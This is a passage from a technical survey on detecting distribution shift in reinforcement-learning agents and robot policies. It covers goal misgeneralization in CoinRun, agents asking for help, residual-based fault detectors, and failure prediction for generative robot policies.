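The task also suited the novelty detector, because network speed was what changed between training and test, and the detector's only inputs were two statistics of network speed. Rotman and colleagues lengthened its window from 5 to 30 steps for the synthetic data because the shorter one did not work well there. The backup did better than the agent on most of the mismatched pairs, so handing over when the network was unfamiliar was usually the right choice. With a worse backup, or an agent that coped better with new networks, the same detector would have given up a lot of good performance. Training the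 detector took under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each of the five agents and four hours for each value network.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

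This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, one that led to the same behaviour as the right goal during training. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward as long as the coin is on the right. The agent is out of its depth in that it fails, but the new level isn't difficult for it. More varied training helps. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that placing the coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins everywhere. But a developer who already knows to vary the coin's position has little need for a detector of this failure.

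Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could notice the problem and ask for help. They trained one agent with PPO on levels with the coin at the end, and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels of the second kind. Whenever its signal crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step. They varied the thresholds and compared methods at the same share of steps with help, rather than assigning a penalty for using the expert.

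The agent asked for help based on one of five scores computed from its actions: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the action it chose, the logit of that action, and the entropy. It collected more coins with each score than with no help, and there was no significant difference between the scores. But it mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had run past the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin.

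If the agent has learned to run right, a coin in the middle of the level gives it no reason to hesitate, because the coin doesn't change which way is right. The agent would have reason to hesitate at the wall, where running right no longer works and where the level always ended in training.

The thresholds provide further evidence that the action scores barely registered the change. Trinh and colleagues took them from percentiles of the scores in the training levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile flags 20% of steps in familiar levels. In the levels with moved coins, it also flagged very close to 20%, and the same was true at other percentiles. If a detector flags the same share of familiar and unfamiliar steps at every threshold, its AUROC for telling them apart is about 0.5. (Help from the expert also changes which situations come up, so this is only a rough reading.)

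Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which scores how far an observation lies from the centre of the training data in a learned space. On raw images it was only slightly better than the action scores. They suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters, the dilution problem that affects many input-side scores. Deep SVDD was clearly better on the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer. With this version, the agent requested help throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no connection between the requests and the appearance of the coin.

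### Why random requests are hard to beat

The most useful baseline in the study asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. It clearly beat all five action scores and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that timing explains this, since random requests also come early in the level, when the agent can still get the coin. Suppose a level lasts 1,000 steps, and the agent reaches the wall after 100 and stays there. If it asks for help on 10% of all steps and is most uncertain at the wall, it may make all 100 requests there. If it asked at random at the same rate, about 10 requests would come in the first 100 steps, while the coin is still within reach.

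Random requests are also quite likely to hit any stretch of the level that lasts a while. If help comes with probability $p$ at each step and the stretch is $n$ steps long, the chance of at least one step of help is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and a passage of 10 steps near the coin, the chance of at least one random request is 89%. A detector that recognised the coin would do better because it could ask on all 10 steps and nowhere else, but it would have to be fairly good to do much better. Random requests help less when the critical moment lasts a single step or when one mistake ends the task.

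All five action scores did better than no help but worse than handing over control at random, so beating "no help" is weak evidence that a signal is useful.

### What a trained helper can use

Trinh and colleagues also used PPO to train two helpers directly on the levels with moved coins, with a reward for reaching the coin. At each step, the helper determined whether the agent or the expert would choose the action. One helper received the raw image, and the other received only the agent's features (its internal activations). A developer would not normally have the test levels to train on, so these helpers' results indicate what is possible. The table shows the share of steps on which the helpers gave control to the expert.

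| Input to the helper | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with the raw image called the expert only when the coin was there, while the other helper tended to call the expert near ledges. Many of the coins in these levels lie on ledges, so help with a jump often leads to a coin even if the helper cannot locate it. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. That would be an example of the information argument from the previous section, because the agent could earn full reward in training without locating the coin and so never learned to.

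The evidence for this is good but indirect, because a helper can fail to use information that is available to it. A probe trained to locate the coin from the agent's features would be a more direct test, but Trinh and colleagues don't report one. The ledge explanation also leaves open why there were fewer than half as many requests with the coin present. If coins are often on ledges and the helper asks near ledges, one would expect more requests.

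Both helpers did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone on its own training levels. The helper with the agent's features used the same kind of activations as Deep SVDD, yet it found a much better time to ask for help, whether or not those activations included the coin. So missing information explains only part of Deep SVDD's failure. Deep SVDD also made poor use of the information it had, because it flags whatever is unusual and a ledge is not unusual. The problem is even clearer with raw images, which always contained the coin but hardly improved Deep SVDD's results.

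Unlabelled images of the new levels may be enough to learn the right goal. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without reward information, went for the coin.

### Twenty-three methods in nineteen environments

A single game is weak evidence for choosing a signal. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with the single-game study, made a much larger comparison across 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent, called the novice, trained on one version of each task and then faced another, usually with larger mazes, harder levels, or new shapes and colours. An expert that could do the new version was available to take over. The numbers below come from the first version of the paper;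 the final version was renamed *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), after the benchmark.

Here, help has a price. If $\bar R$ is the average reward per step that the expert earns on its own, each step with the expert earns

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar R,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, so $\bar R = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, each request costs 0.04 points, and an agent that always defers keeps 6 of the 10. At $\alpha = 1$ it keeps nothing. A method's final score combines its results over a range of $\alpha$, because different users will value the expert's time differently.

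The 23 methods were three fixed rules (always defer, never defer, toss a coin), random requests at a tuned rate, five scores from the novice's logits, seven versions of Deep SVDD with different inputs, and seven helpers trained on the test tasks, like those in the CoinRun study.

All the tuned methods need a threshold or a rate, which the developer has to choose without access to the expert or the new tasks. To choose it, Danesh and colleagues train a weaker copy of the novice, use the original novice as the expert, and keep the setting that works best on the training tasks. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best method used this procedure. It requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks. They also left out environments where they couldn't make a suitable weak copy, and noticed that the procedure worked poorly in many of those, so the 19 are probably the easier cases.

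No method came first in more than 3 environments. Random requests at a tuned rate again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. The logit scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly video games and robot tasks. Danesh and colleagues recommend the logit scores, which need less computation, where the shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than the look of the environment.

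The comparison with Deep SVDD may be unreliable. Danesh and colleagues used untuned default settings for it. A more serious problem is that their main text treats observations far from the centre as unfamiliar, but in the appendix the novice calls the expert when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. If the experiments followed the appendix, the novice asked for help in the situations that looked most familiar. The code of duo_ai, a related software library, contains the same rule. The appendix may misdescribe what was done, and the library may not have produced the published results, but until someone checks, the 10 out of 19 is weak evidence against novelty detection.

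The results for the trained helpers don't depend on this rule. To find out what limited the ordinary methods, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part at a time. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions hardly helped, except in two games. Replacing the thresholds with helpers trained on the test tasks brought large improvements in 10 of the 19 environments. They think the main limitation is that a single threshold on a single score is too simple.

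Packing boxes, one of the robot tasks, illustrates this. The worst trained helper received only the novice's action probabilities and scored 0.83. The best ordinary method, a threshold on a score from the logits, scored 0.73. The probabilities evidently contained useful information that the threshold could not extract, although the helper had also practiced on the test tasks.

In 15 of the 19 environments, trained helpers that saw the raw observations did better than those that saw only the novice's features or probabilities. The difference was small in the grid mazes, where an observation is a short list of symbols and the novice presumably keeps most of it. The advantage of raw observations agrees with the CoinRun result, but it has two possible explanations. The novice's features may lack important details, or a helper that learns its own features from the raw observations may get ones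 that suit its job better.

### Whether the results conflict

Novelty detection beat action-based signals in the video player and in CoinRun, but lost to them in 10 of the 19 environments. The studies differ in nearly every other respect, so these results do not necessarily contradict each other.

| | Rotman and colleagues | Trinh and colleagues | Danesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Network speeds | Position of the coin | Mostly difficulty, or new objects |
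| Action-based signal | Disagreement between five agents | Uncertainty of one agent | Uncertainty of one agent |
| Input to the novelty detector | Two statistics of network speed | Images or the agent's features | Observations, features, probabilities |
| Backup | Simple rule | Expert, free of charge | Expert, at a price |
| Basis for comparison | Equal performance on familiar data | Equal share of steps with help | Best threshold in a rehearsal |

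The action-based signals are different quantities. Rotman and colleagues' explanation, that equally good agents choose different actions, does not apply to the entropy of a single agent. Neither Trinh and colleagues nor Danesh and colleagues tested value disagreement, which did well in the video player.

The two studies also involve different failures. An agent trained on easy levels may not have learned to cross a wider gap. No action has worked for it in similar situations, so its action probabilities may well spread out, and a logit score can detect that before the agent jumps. In climber, one of the video games, thresholds on the logits did about as well as the trained helpers. Danesh and colleagues report that the novice handled difficult but familiar obstacles itself and passed new kinds of gap to the expert. When the coin moves, by contrast, the agent can still do what it learned to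 do, and it stays confident while doing the wrong thing. Both studies include a game called CoinRun, but Danesh and colleagues trained on easy levels and tested on hard ones, so even there they tested for a lack of skill.

The results are compatible if decision signals detect when an agent lacks skill but not when it pursues the wrong goal. This is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it. A proper test would run the same agent and detectors on both kinds of failure, for example on harder CoinRun levels and on levels where only the coin has moved.

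Standard ways of classifying shifts don't capture this distinction. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts them by which part of the task changes: the starting state, the way the world responds to actions, the reward or the observations. Moving the coin and widening a gap in the level both change the starting state. Both leave the reward rule the same, since the coin was always worth 10 points, but they differ in what the agent learned.

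A newer benchmark also leaves the question open. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance introduced while an agent landed a simulated spacecraft. Several detectors were good at finding disturbed observations, but delayed observations and altered responses to the agent's actions remained difficult to detect. An agent's observations change during every episode even without a disturbance, for example as the spacecraft nears the ground, so the benchmark compared disturbed flights with normal ones at the same time step. But the detectors work from a record of what happened and don't use the agent's probabilities or activations. The benchmark also scores them on whether they detect the disturbance, not on whether they predict a crash.

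### Using novelty and uncertainty together

Checking whether the situation is new can resolve some of the ambiguity in a decision signal. *Venture* (2026) does this for robot policies built on vision-language models. For each observation, the robot samples several action sequences (eight, in the paper's measurements) and measures their spread. If the policy is competent in a familiar state, a wide spread there means the task can be done in several ways. In a new state, it means the policy hasn't learned what to do. Rotman and colleagues' explanation is similar, but it applies to five separate agents instead of samples from one policy. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) also separates novelty from competence, which it infers from a value estimate and the disagreement between five other value estimates.

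Both papers use the signals to decide where a robot should explore during training, so they are not evidence that the combination improves handovers. For a handover, the idea might look like this:

| | Actions agree | Actions spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Carry on | Probably several good options |
| New | Harmless novelty or a confident mistake | Probably ignorance, so hand over |

The moved coin belongs in the lower left cell, if the novelty detector registers it at all. A value estimate probably wouldn't help there, because the agent has learned that reward comes at the right-hand end, and its estimate should stay high as it runs past the coin.

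In this case, an agent that relies on entropy alone would ask for help when it doesn't need it and fail to ask when it does. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) lets an agent consult a vision-language model when its entropy, as a share of the maximum, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the agent has four actions, so its entropy can be at most 2 bits. If it is split evenly between two equally good ways round an obstacle, the share is 0.5 and it asks for help. If it gives 97% to running right and 1% to each of the other actions, the share is 0.12 and it runs past the coin without asking. The method is meant for training, where this matters less. An agent that has just started learning is uncertain about most things and can use the advice. The reward will also eventually correct it where it is confidently wrong, whereas a deployed agent usually gets no such correction.

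Handing over control requires someone to take over. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that an expert is rarely available when a shift occurs, and proposes an ensemble of policies that repairs itself. Each member outputs an uncertainty estimate, more confident members get more weight in the joint action, and the others then learn from that action. In simulated control tasks with shifted, failed or noisy sensors, ensembles recovered only if developers had hidden random parts of the observation from the members. The method needs some members that still choose good actions after the shift, so it would not help an ensemble of CoinRun agents that had all learned to run right.

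## When the world responds differently to the same actions

Some faults leave both the observation and the decision looking normal. Suppose a worn motor gives a delivery vehicle half its usual push. The vehicle is in a familiar place, and the policy is rightly confident that it should drive forward. The fault shows only when someone compares the command with its result. A heavier load or a delayed sensor can go unnoticed in the same way.

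When the world starts responding differently to the same actions, the change shows up in the residual, the gap between the predicted and the actual next observation. Control engineers used residuals to find faults in machines long before anyone applied them to reinforcement learning.

### The control engineer's test

The test needs a model of the machine. In the standard linear version,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t,$$

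where $x_t$ is the machine's state (its position and speed, say), $u_t$ the command, $y_t$ the sensor reading, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ random disturbances with covariances $Q$ and $R$. Sensors rarely measure the whole state, so a program called an observer keeps an estimate $\hat x_t$. At each step it uses the command to predict the next state, compares the predicted reading with the real one, and corrects the estimate:

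$$\hat x^-_{t+1} = A\hat x_t + B u_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - C\hat x^-_{t+1}, \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = \hat x^-_{t+1} + K r_{t+1}.$$

Here $r$ is the residual, which engineers also call the innovation. In a simple observer, the engineer chooses a fixed $K$. A Kalman filter instead computes the $K$ that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate. To do so, it keeps track of that error's covariance $P_t$, which also yields the expected covariance of the residual:

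$$S_{t+1} = C\,(A P_t A^\top + Q)\,C^\top + R.$$

The test then measures the residual relative to its usual spread:

$$d_t = r_t^\top S_t^{-1} r_t.$$

If the model is right and the disturbances are Gaussian, $d_t$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor reading. The threshold that $d_t$ exceeds 5% of the time on a working machine is 3.84 for one reading and 15.5 for eight.

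Suppose a command should move the vehicle 2 metres, but it moves only 1. Neither number is unusual by itself, because the vehicle is often told to move 2 metres and often moves 1 metre when told to. But the residual is −1, and if its standard deviation is 0.2, then $d = (-1)^2/0.2^2 = 25$, far above 3.84. A working vehicle would produce a residual this large about once in 1.7 million steps.

In practice a 5% threshold is too lax for a test that runs all the time. With ten readings a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. A stricter threshold fixes that but misses small faults, so engineers often add up evidence over time. If the vehicle moves 1.8 metres instead of 2, the average residual is only one standard deviation from zero, and the 5% test detects the fault on about 17% of steps. The average of 16 independent residuals has a standard deviation of 0.05, so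 the same fault is now four standard deviations from zero and the test detects it 98% of the time. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM) does something similar without a fixed window:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + d_t - k).$$

The constant $k$ is slightly above the normal average of $d_t$, so $g_t$ stays near zero until the residuals grow.

The test doesn't identify the cause, because a worn motor, a slippery road and a faulty distance sensor can all produce the same residual. It can also miss an attack, since an attacker can sometimes falsify sensor readings without changing the residuals.

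### Learned models of the world

Nobody can write down accurate matrices for a walking robot, so reinforcement learning researchers train a neural network to predict the next observation. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) tested this in seven simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to walking on four legs. They introduced four kinds of sensor fault (noise, a dead sensor, a wrong scale and slow drift) and four changes to the physics (wind from either side, different gravity, and altered parts such as a weaker engine). They kept the faults mild enough that the agent didn't crash straight away, since a crash is easy to detect.

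The detectors were worse at finding changes in physics than sensor faults, even though changes in physics tended to reduce the agent's reward more. Averaged over four prediction models, AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the task, but only between 0.77 and 0.83 for changed physics. In LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing task, the agent's average reward fell from 214 to between 124 and 186 with sensor faults, and to between 81 and 118 with changed physics.

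With CUSUM, the detectors raised alarms about 5 to 7 steps after the fault on average. But they also raised alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps, and Danesh and Fern think this rate would have to fall by orders of magnitude for practical use. Their models predict from earlier observations without using the action. This can work when the policy is fixed, because the model can learn what the agent usually does next, but it is weaker than the control engineer's test. Danesh and Fern compared prediction models only with each other, not with novelty detection or policy uncertainty.

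*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) presents PEDM, a detector that takes the agent's action into account. PEDM is an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state from the current state and action. It draws 200 samples from each network and measures how far these 1,000 predictions are from the actual next state. Haider and colleagues tested it on a cart with a pole and three simulated robots, with changes such as an extra force on a robot arm. PEDM did better than the other detectors on nearly all the changes in dynamics, and tied with Danesh and Fern's best method on sensor faults.

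Haider and colleagues also define which changes a detector should find. They want an alarm when a change is severe enough to hurt the agent's performance, but don't expect one if the agent performs as well as before. This is close to judging a detector by the agent's model scope, although their detector has no access to the agent's performance.

### Faults that look normal at every step

Dust on a camera lens causes a long run of similar errors, each of which may be small enough to pass for ordinary noise. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) designed tests for this problem in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with random noise that was independent from step to step. Partway through a test episode, the noise stayed equally strong, but each value began to depend on earlier ones.

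PEDM mostly failed to detect the change. Its AUROC averaged 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the state. The exception was Reacher, a simulated arm, where it scored 0.81 to 0.87 when each noise value in the observations depended on the previous one.

Control engineers check for this kind of fault by testing whether a Kalman filter's residuals are correlated over time. A correct filter's residuals are independent, so correlated residuals suggest a fault even if each one is small. PEDM squares its errors, which discards their signs and most of this evidence.

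Nasvytis and colleagues propose DEXTER, a detector that ignores actions. It computes statistics of the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and scores how unusual they are compared with training. With noisy observations, its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 on the cart with a pole and on Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that the agent has to swing up.

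On Haider and colleagues' changes, the result depended on severity. For severe changes to the cart with a pole, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER 0.55 to 0.71. For minor changes, PEDM scored 0.59 to 0.82 and DEXTER 0.72 to 0.76. DEXTER's advantage on most of the minor changes may not be a benefit in a failure monitor, because these changes hardly affect the agent's reward and an alarm about them is usually a false alarm. PEDM's score of only 0.56 on a severe change to Reacher's body mass is more worrying.

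### A guarantee and its assumptions

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) promises a minimum detection rate. Prashant and colleagues train five conditional autoencoders, networks that compress the next state and rebuild it using the current state as extra input. Rebuilding should be less accurate when the transition between the two states is unfamiliar. They then record $n$ reconstruction errors in the training environment and sort them from smallest to largest. For a chosen $\delta$, the threshold is the error at position $\lfloor \delta n \rfloor$, and the detector raises an alarm if none of the five errors falls below it. They say this guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$.

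However, the threshold is set using only familiar data, so it can only guarantee how often familiar transitions exceed it. If the calibration data are representative, this happens with probability of about $1-\delta$. Foreign transitions exceed the threshold at least as often only if the shift doesn't make the errors smaller, which has to be assumed. For example, a robot arm with a dead motor stays still, and a network may reconstruct that more accurately than a normal movement.

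Meeting the guarantee also causes many false alarms. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold lies near the bottom of the normal errors, so a single network would flag about 95% of familiar transitions too. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reduce false alarms by using five networks and flagging a transition only when all five errors exceed the threshold. But this also reduces detections, because if each network misses 5% of foreign transitions, the group could miss up to 25%. They report AUROC and not the detection rate at a chosen $\delta$, so their experiments don't test the guarantee.

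The experiments are more useful for comparing residuals with uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC for detecting changed physics, such as different gravity, a longer pole or stronger motors. The uncertainty scores come from randomly switching off units or connections in the agent's network.

| Detector | LunarLander | Ant | Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition estimation | 0.714 | 0.860 | 0.696 | 0.737 |
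| PEDM | 0.632 | 0.853 | 0.700 | 0.647 |
| Uncertainty, units off | 0.583 | 0.376 | 0.614 | 0.669 |
| Uncertainty, connections off | 0.548 | 0.641 | 0.625 | 0.750 |

Transition estimation beat both uncertainty scores in three of the four tasks. This makes sense because an agent in altered gravity can pass through familiar states, where its estimates are no less certain than usual. When the physics stayed the same and the task was to detect rarely visited states, switching off units did about as well as transition estimation, scoring 0.755 to 0.877 compared with 0.771 to 0.936.

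### Running the prediction backwards

The most thorough comparison with novelty detection is also the most recent. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested 15 detectors in six tasks, with ten separately trained agents per task. Their own detector, ACTI, uses a forward model $q_f$ that predicts the next state and a reverse model $q_r$ that works back to the previous one:

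$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

Some normal steps are hard to predict in both directions, and the subtraction should cancel that difficulty. Both models assume Gaussian errors, so $-\log q_f$ is half the control engineer's $d_t$ plus a constant.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC, at 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Without its reverse model, ACTI had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this forward-only version. The gains came mainly from averaging the score over 20 steps, and to a lesser extent from correcting for normal changes during an episode and from using the action.

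These averages provide little evidence about changed dynamics because they cover only the four faults whose strength could be controlled in all six tasks. Three of those faults alter the recorded observations, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. Tests in individual tasks are more relevant. In the table, "scaled" means each change in the state was larger than it should have been, as if the machine had become lighter or its motors stronger, and "delayed" means observations arrived up to ten steps late.

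| Detector | LunarLander, scaled | Acrobot, scaled | Breakout, scaled | LunarLander, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the state | 0.545 | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.504 |
| Density of the state | 0.602 | 0.554 | 0.784 | 0.509 |
| Disagreement between dynamics models | 0.536 | 0.587 | 0.843 | 0.518 |
| Prediction error, one model | 0.686 | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.688 |
| PEDM | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.727 | 0.733 |

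In LunarLander and Acrobot, the two novelty scores were close to chance, and the prediction errors did clearly better. Disagreement between dynamics models also did poorly because it doesn't take the outcome into account, even though the models receive the action. The results were different in Breakout, a simplified video game, perhaps because the fault there alters the observations fed back to the agent and makes them look strange.

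The benefit of including the action is clearest when observations are delayed. An old reading still looks plausible, and a version of ACTI without actions scored 0.517, compared with about 0.68 with them. Averaged over the four main faults, using the action added only 0.010, probably because these agents nearly always take the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state.

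In OOD-RL-Bench, the earlier benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, state density was the best detector of a stuck actuator, with an AUROC of 0.919. This fault is easy for novelty detection because a lander that keeps firing the wrong engine soon reaches unfamiliar positions. The residual is most useful when a fault leaves the machine in familiar states, or before the machine has left them. Neither the benchmark nor the later study included a score from the agent's own action probabilities or value estimates.

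### Rising errors in normal episodes

Prediction errors can rise during an episode without any fault. In LunarLander, for example, contact with the ground is harder to predict than free flight. If a test compares steps after a fault with earlier steps in the same episode, a detector gets credit for merely distinguishing late steps from early ones.

To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues took normal landings and labelled everything after the first third of the 500 steps as faulty. PEDM and four other detectors scored AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68, even though there was no fault to detect. A detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart reached 0.81. When the benchmark compared flights at the same time step, PEDM's average AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.874, and the trajectory detector's fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

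The same problem distorted comparisons in the later study. In a pilot with one agent and no such control, using the action seemed to add 0.09 to AUROC, nine times the final estimate. Danesh and Fern, Haider and colleagues, and Nasvytis and colleagues compared steps before and after the fault in the same episodes. They introduced faults at random times, but the faulty steps still came later on average, so some of their figures may be too high. The effect can't have been large everywhere, since PEDM scored close to 0.5 in several of the tests with correlated noise.

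A monitor can correct for the drift in use by comparing its score with the normal average $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ for that time step:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

In the ACTI tests, this raised AUROC by only 0.009 compared with a single average for all steps, but alarms came 16 steps sooner. The method requires episodes that unfold on a similar schedule, such as landings, so it doesn't suit a delivery vehicle that makes stops of varying length all day.

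### Alarms that come after the action

A residual can be computed only after the world has responded. If a vehicle's brakes are worn, the residuals stay normal until it brakes and doesn't slow down enough. A backup controller may still have time to steer away, but if an action can't be undone, the alarm comes too late.

Most methods add further delay. Danesh and Fern found that predicting 20 steps ahead can help detect slow sensor drift, but a detector that does this can't check each prediction until 20 steps later. For faults of medium strength, averaging ACTI's score over 20 steps instead of one raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

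The threshold can matter even more. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM had the best AUROC of eight detectors, 0.927, for separating landings with scaled movements from normal ones. But its threshold was set at the highest score on normal validation data, and it raised its alarm an average of 297 steps after the fault, out of a possible 334. A detector based on statistics of recent observations had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 and raised its alarm after 27 steps.

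### When the dynamics model is out of its depth

A large residual can mean that the world has changed or that the model is wrong. Learned dynamics models usually train on the agent's normal behaviour, which in both studies by Mittag and colleagues meant 30 episodes. If the agent takes a harmless detour into a region those episodes don't cover, the prediction may be poor even though the physics hasn't changed.

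The control engineer's version has this weakness too. If the vehicle's residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 but the engineer assumes 0.2, the 5% threshold produces false alarms on about 19% of steps. A Kalman filter can also hide a fault, because each correction moves the estimate towards the sensor readings. If a position sensor drifts slowly enough, the estimate drifts with it and the residuals remain small.

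A small residual also doesn't mean that the agent is competent. When the CoinRun agent runs past the moved coin, the game responds to every step exactly as it did in training. A lander far from its pad may still fall predictably. Mittag and colleagues tried to cover such cases by adding a novelty score for the combination of state and action. The score didn't improve the results, but their tests introduced faults rather than just moving the agent to an unfamiliar place.

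The agent may also cope with a fault that the residual detects correctly, for instance by pushing harder when the load is heavier. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with several detectors that showed how hard it is in practice to tell such harmless changes from dangerous ones.

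## Telling harmless novelty from coming failure in robots and vehicles

Many robot arms learn by imitation. A policy trains on recordings of people doing a task and learns to produce similar movements. It often works with objects and scenes that were not in the recordings, and it sometimes fails in scenes that look ordinary.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a large general-purpose policy on simulated tabletop tasks. In one group of tasks, the policy succeeded in 97.8% of runs when they changed the colour, texture or size of the objects, but in only 43.8% when they moved the objects, although both kinds of scene were new. In one failure, the robot picked up the bowl correctly and then put it down where the plate had stood in training.

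These policies can fail in ordinary scenes because they generate their movements partly at random. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy can draw a bad movement by chance. In the Coffee Bean task described in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), failures arise by chance from ordinary actions and affect only a small part of the image.

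The success rates that Römer and colleagues report for three simulated tasks show how far this limits novelty detection. Suppose a detector could tell perfectly whether the experimenters had changed a scene, and raised an alarm in every changed scene and in no other. Its results would be:

| Task | Success, familiar scenes | Success, changed scenes | Failures caught | Successes cleared | Balanced accuracy |
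|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 89% | 57% | 92% | 34% | 0.63 |
| Stacking blocks | 60% | 36% | 83% | 36% | 0.59 |
| PushT | 40% | 29% | 54% | 58% | 0.56 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (the share of failures that trigger an alarm) and the share of successes that don't, so 0.5 is chance. In PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the policy fails in 60% of familiar scenes, so even perfect novelty detection predicts failure little better than chance.

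### FIPER's two scores

Römer and colleagues' method, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the scene looks unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. It monitors generative policies, which turn random noise into a chunk of 8 or 16 future actions. The robot carries out the first 4 or 8 and then plans again.

The novelty score is the error of random network distillation on the policy's embedding of the observation. The distillation network is trained on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

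For the action score, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 chunks at the same moment. For each future step $i$, it divides the space around the robot's hand into cells and computes the share $p_c^i$ of sampled positions that fall into each cell $c$. The action-chunk entropy adds up the entropies of all $H$ steps:

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\sum_c p_c^i \log_2 p_c^i.$$

Römer and colleagues prefer entropy to variance because a task often has several good solutions. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and its sampled positions are split evenly between 10 cm to the left and 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the samples fill only two 1 cm cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. Now suppose the policy has learned no clear place to grasp, and its samples spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells. The variance is only about 5 cm², but the entropy is 3 bits.

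Entropy doesn't completely solve the problem, because eight equally good options would also give 3 bits. A threshold that varies over the run helps if successful runs have just as many options at the same point.

The evidence that entropy predicts failure better than variance is mixed. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, found that variance caught only 26% of failures when two robots had to close a box. In Lee and Har's simulations, entropy had an average AUROC of 0.843 and variance 0.814, but on a real robot variance did better, 0.803 to 0.716. Lee and Har used only five samples per step, so their entropy could not exceed 2.3 bits and was only a rough estimate.

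FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent planning steps, because a policy can often recover from one odd image but rarely from a long series. Agia and colleagues instead add up their score from the start of the run. Römer and colleagues object that failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so a running total partly measures how long the robot has been working. A plain timer would be a useful baseline for methods that use a running total.

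### Thresholds from successful runs

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold using successful runs alone. In the simplest version, a developer records $M$ successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these maxima from lowest to highest. For a chosen false alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the maximum at position

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places in the ranking. It therefore exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\delta$. With 50 runs and $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold is the 46th-lowest maximum.

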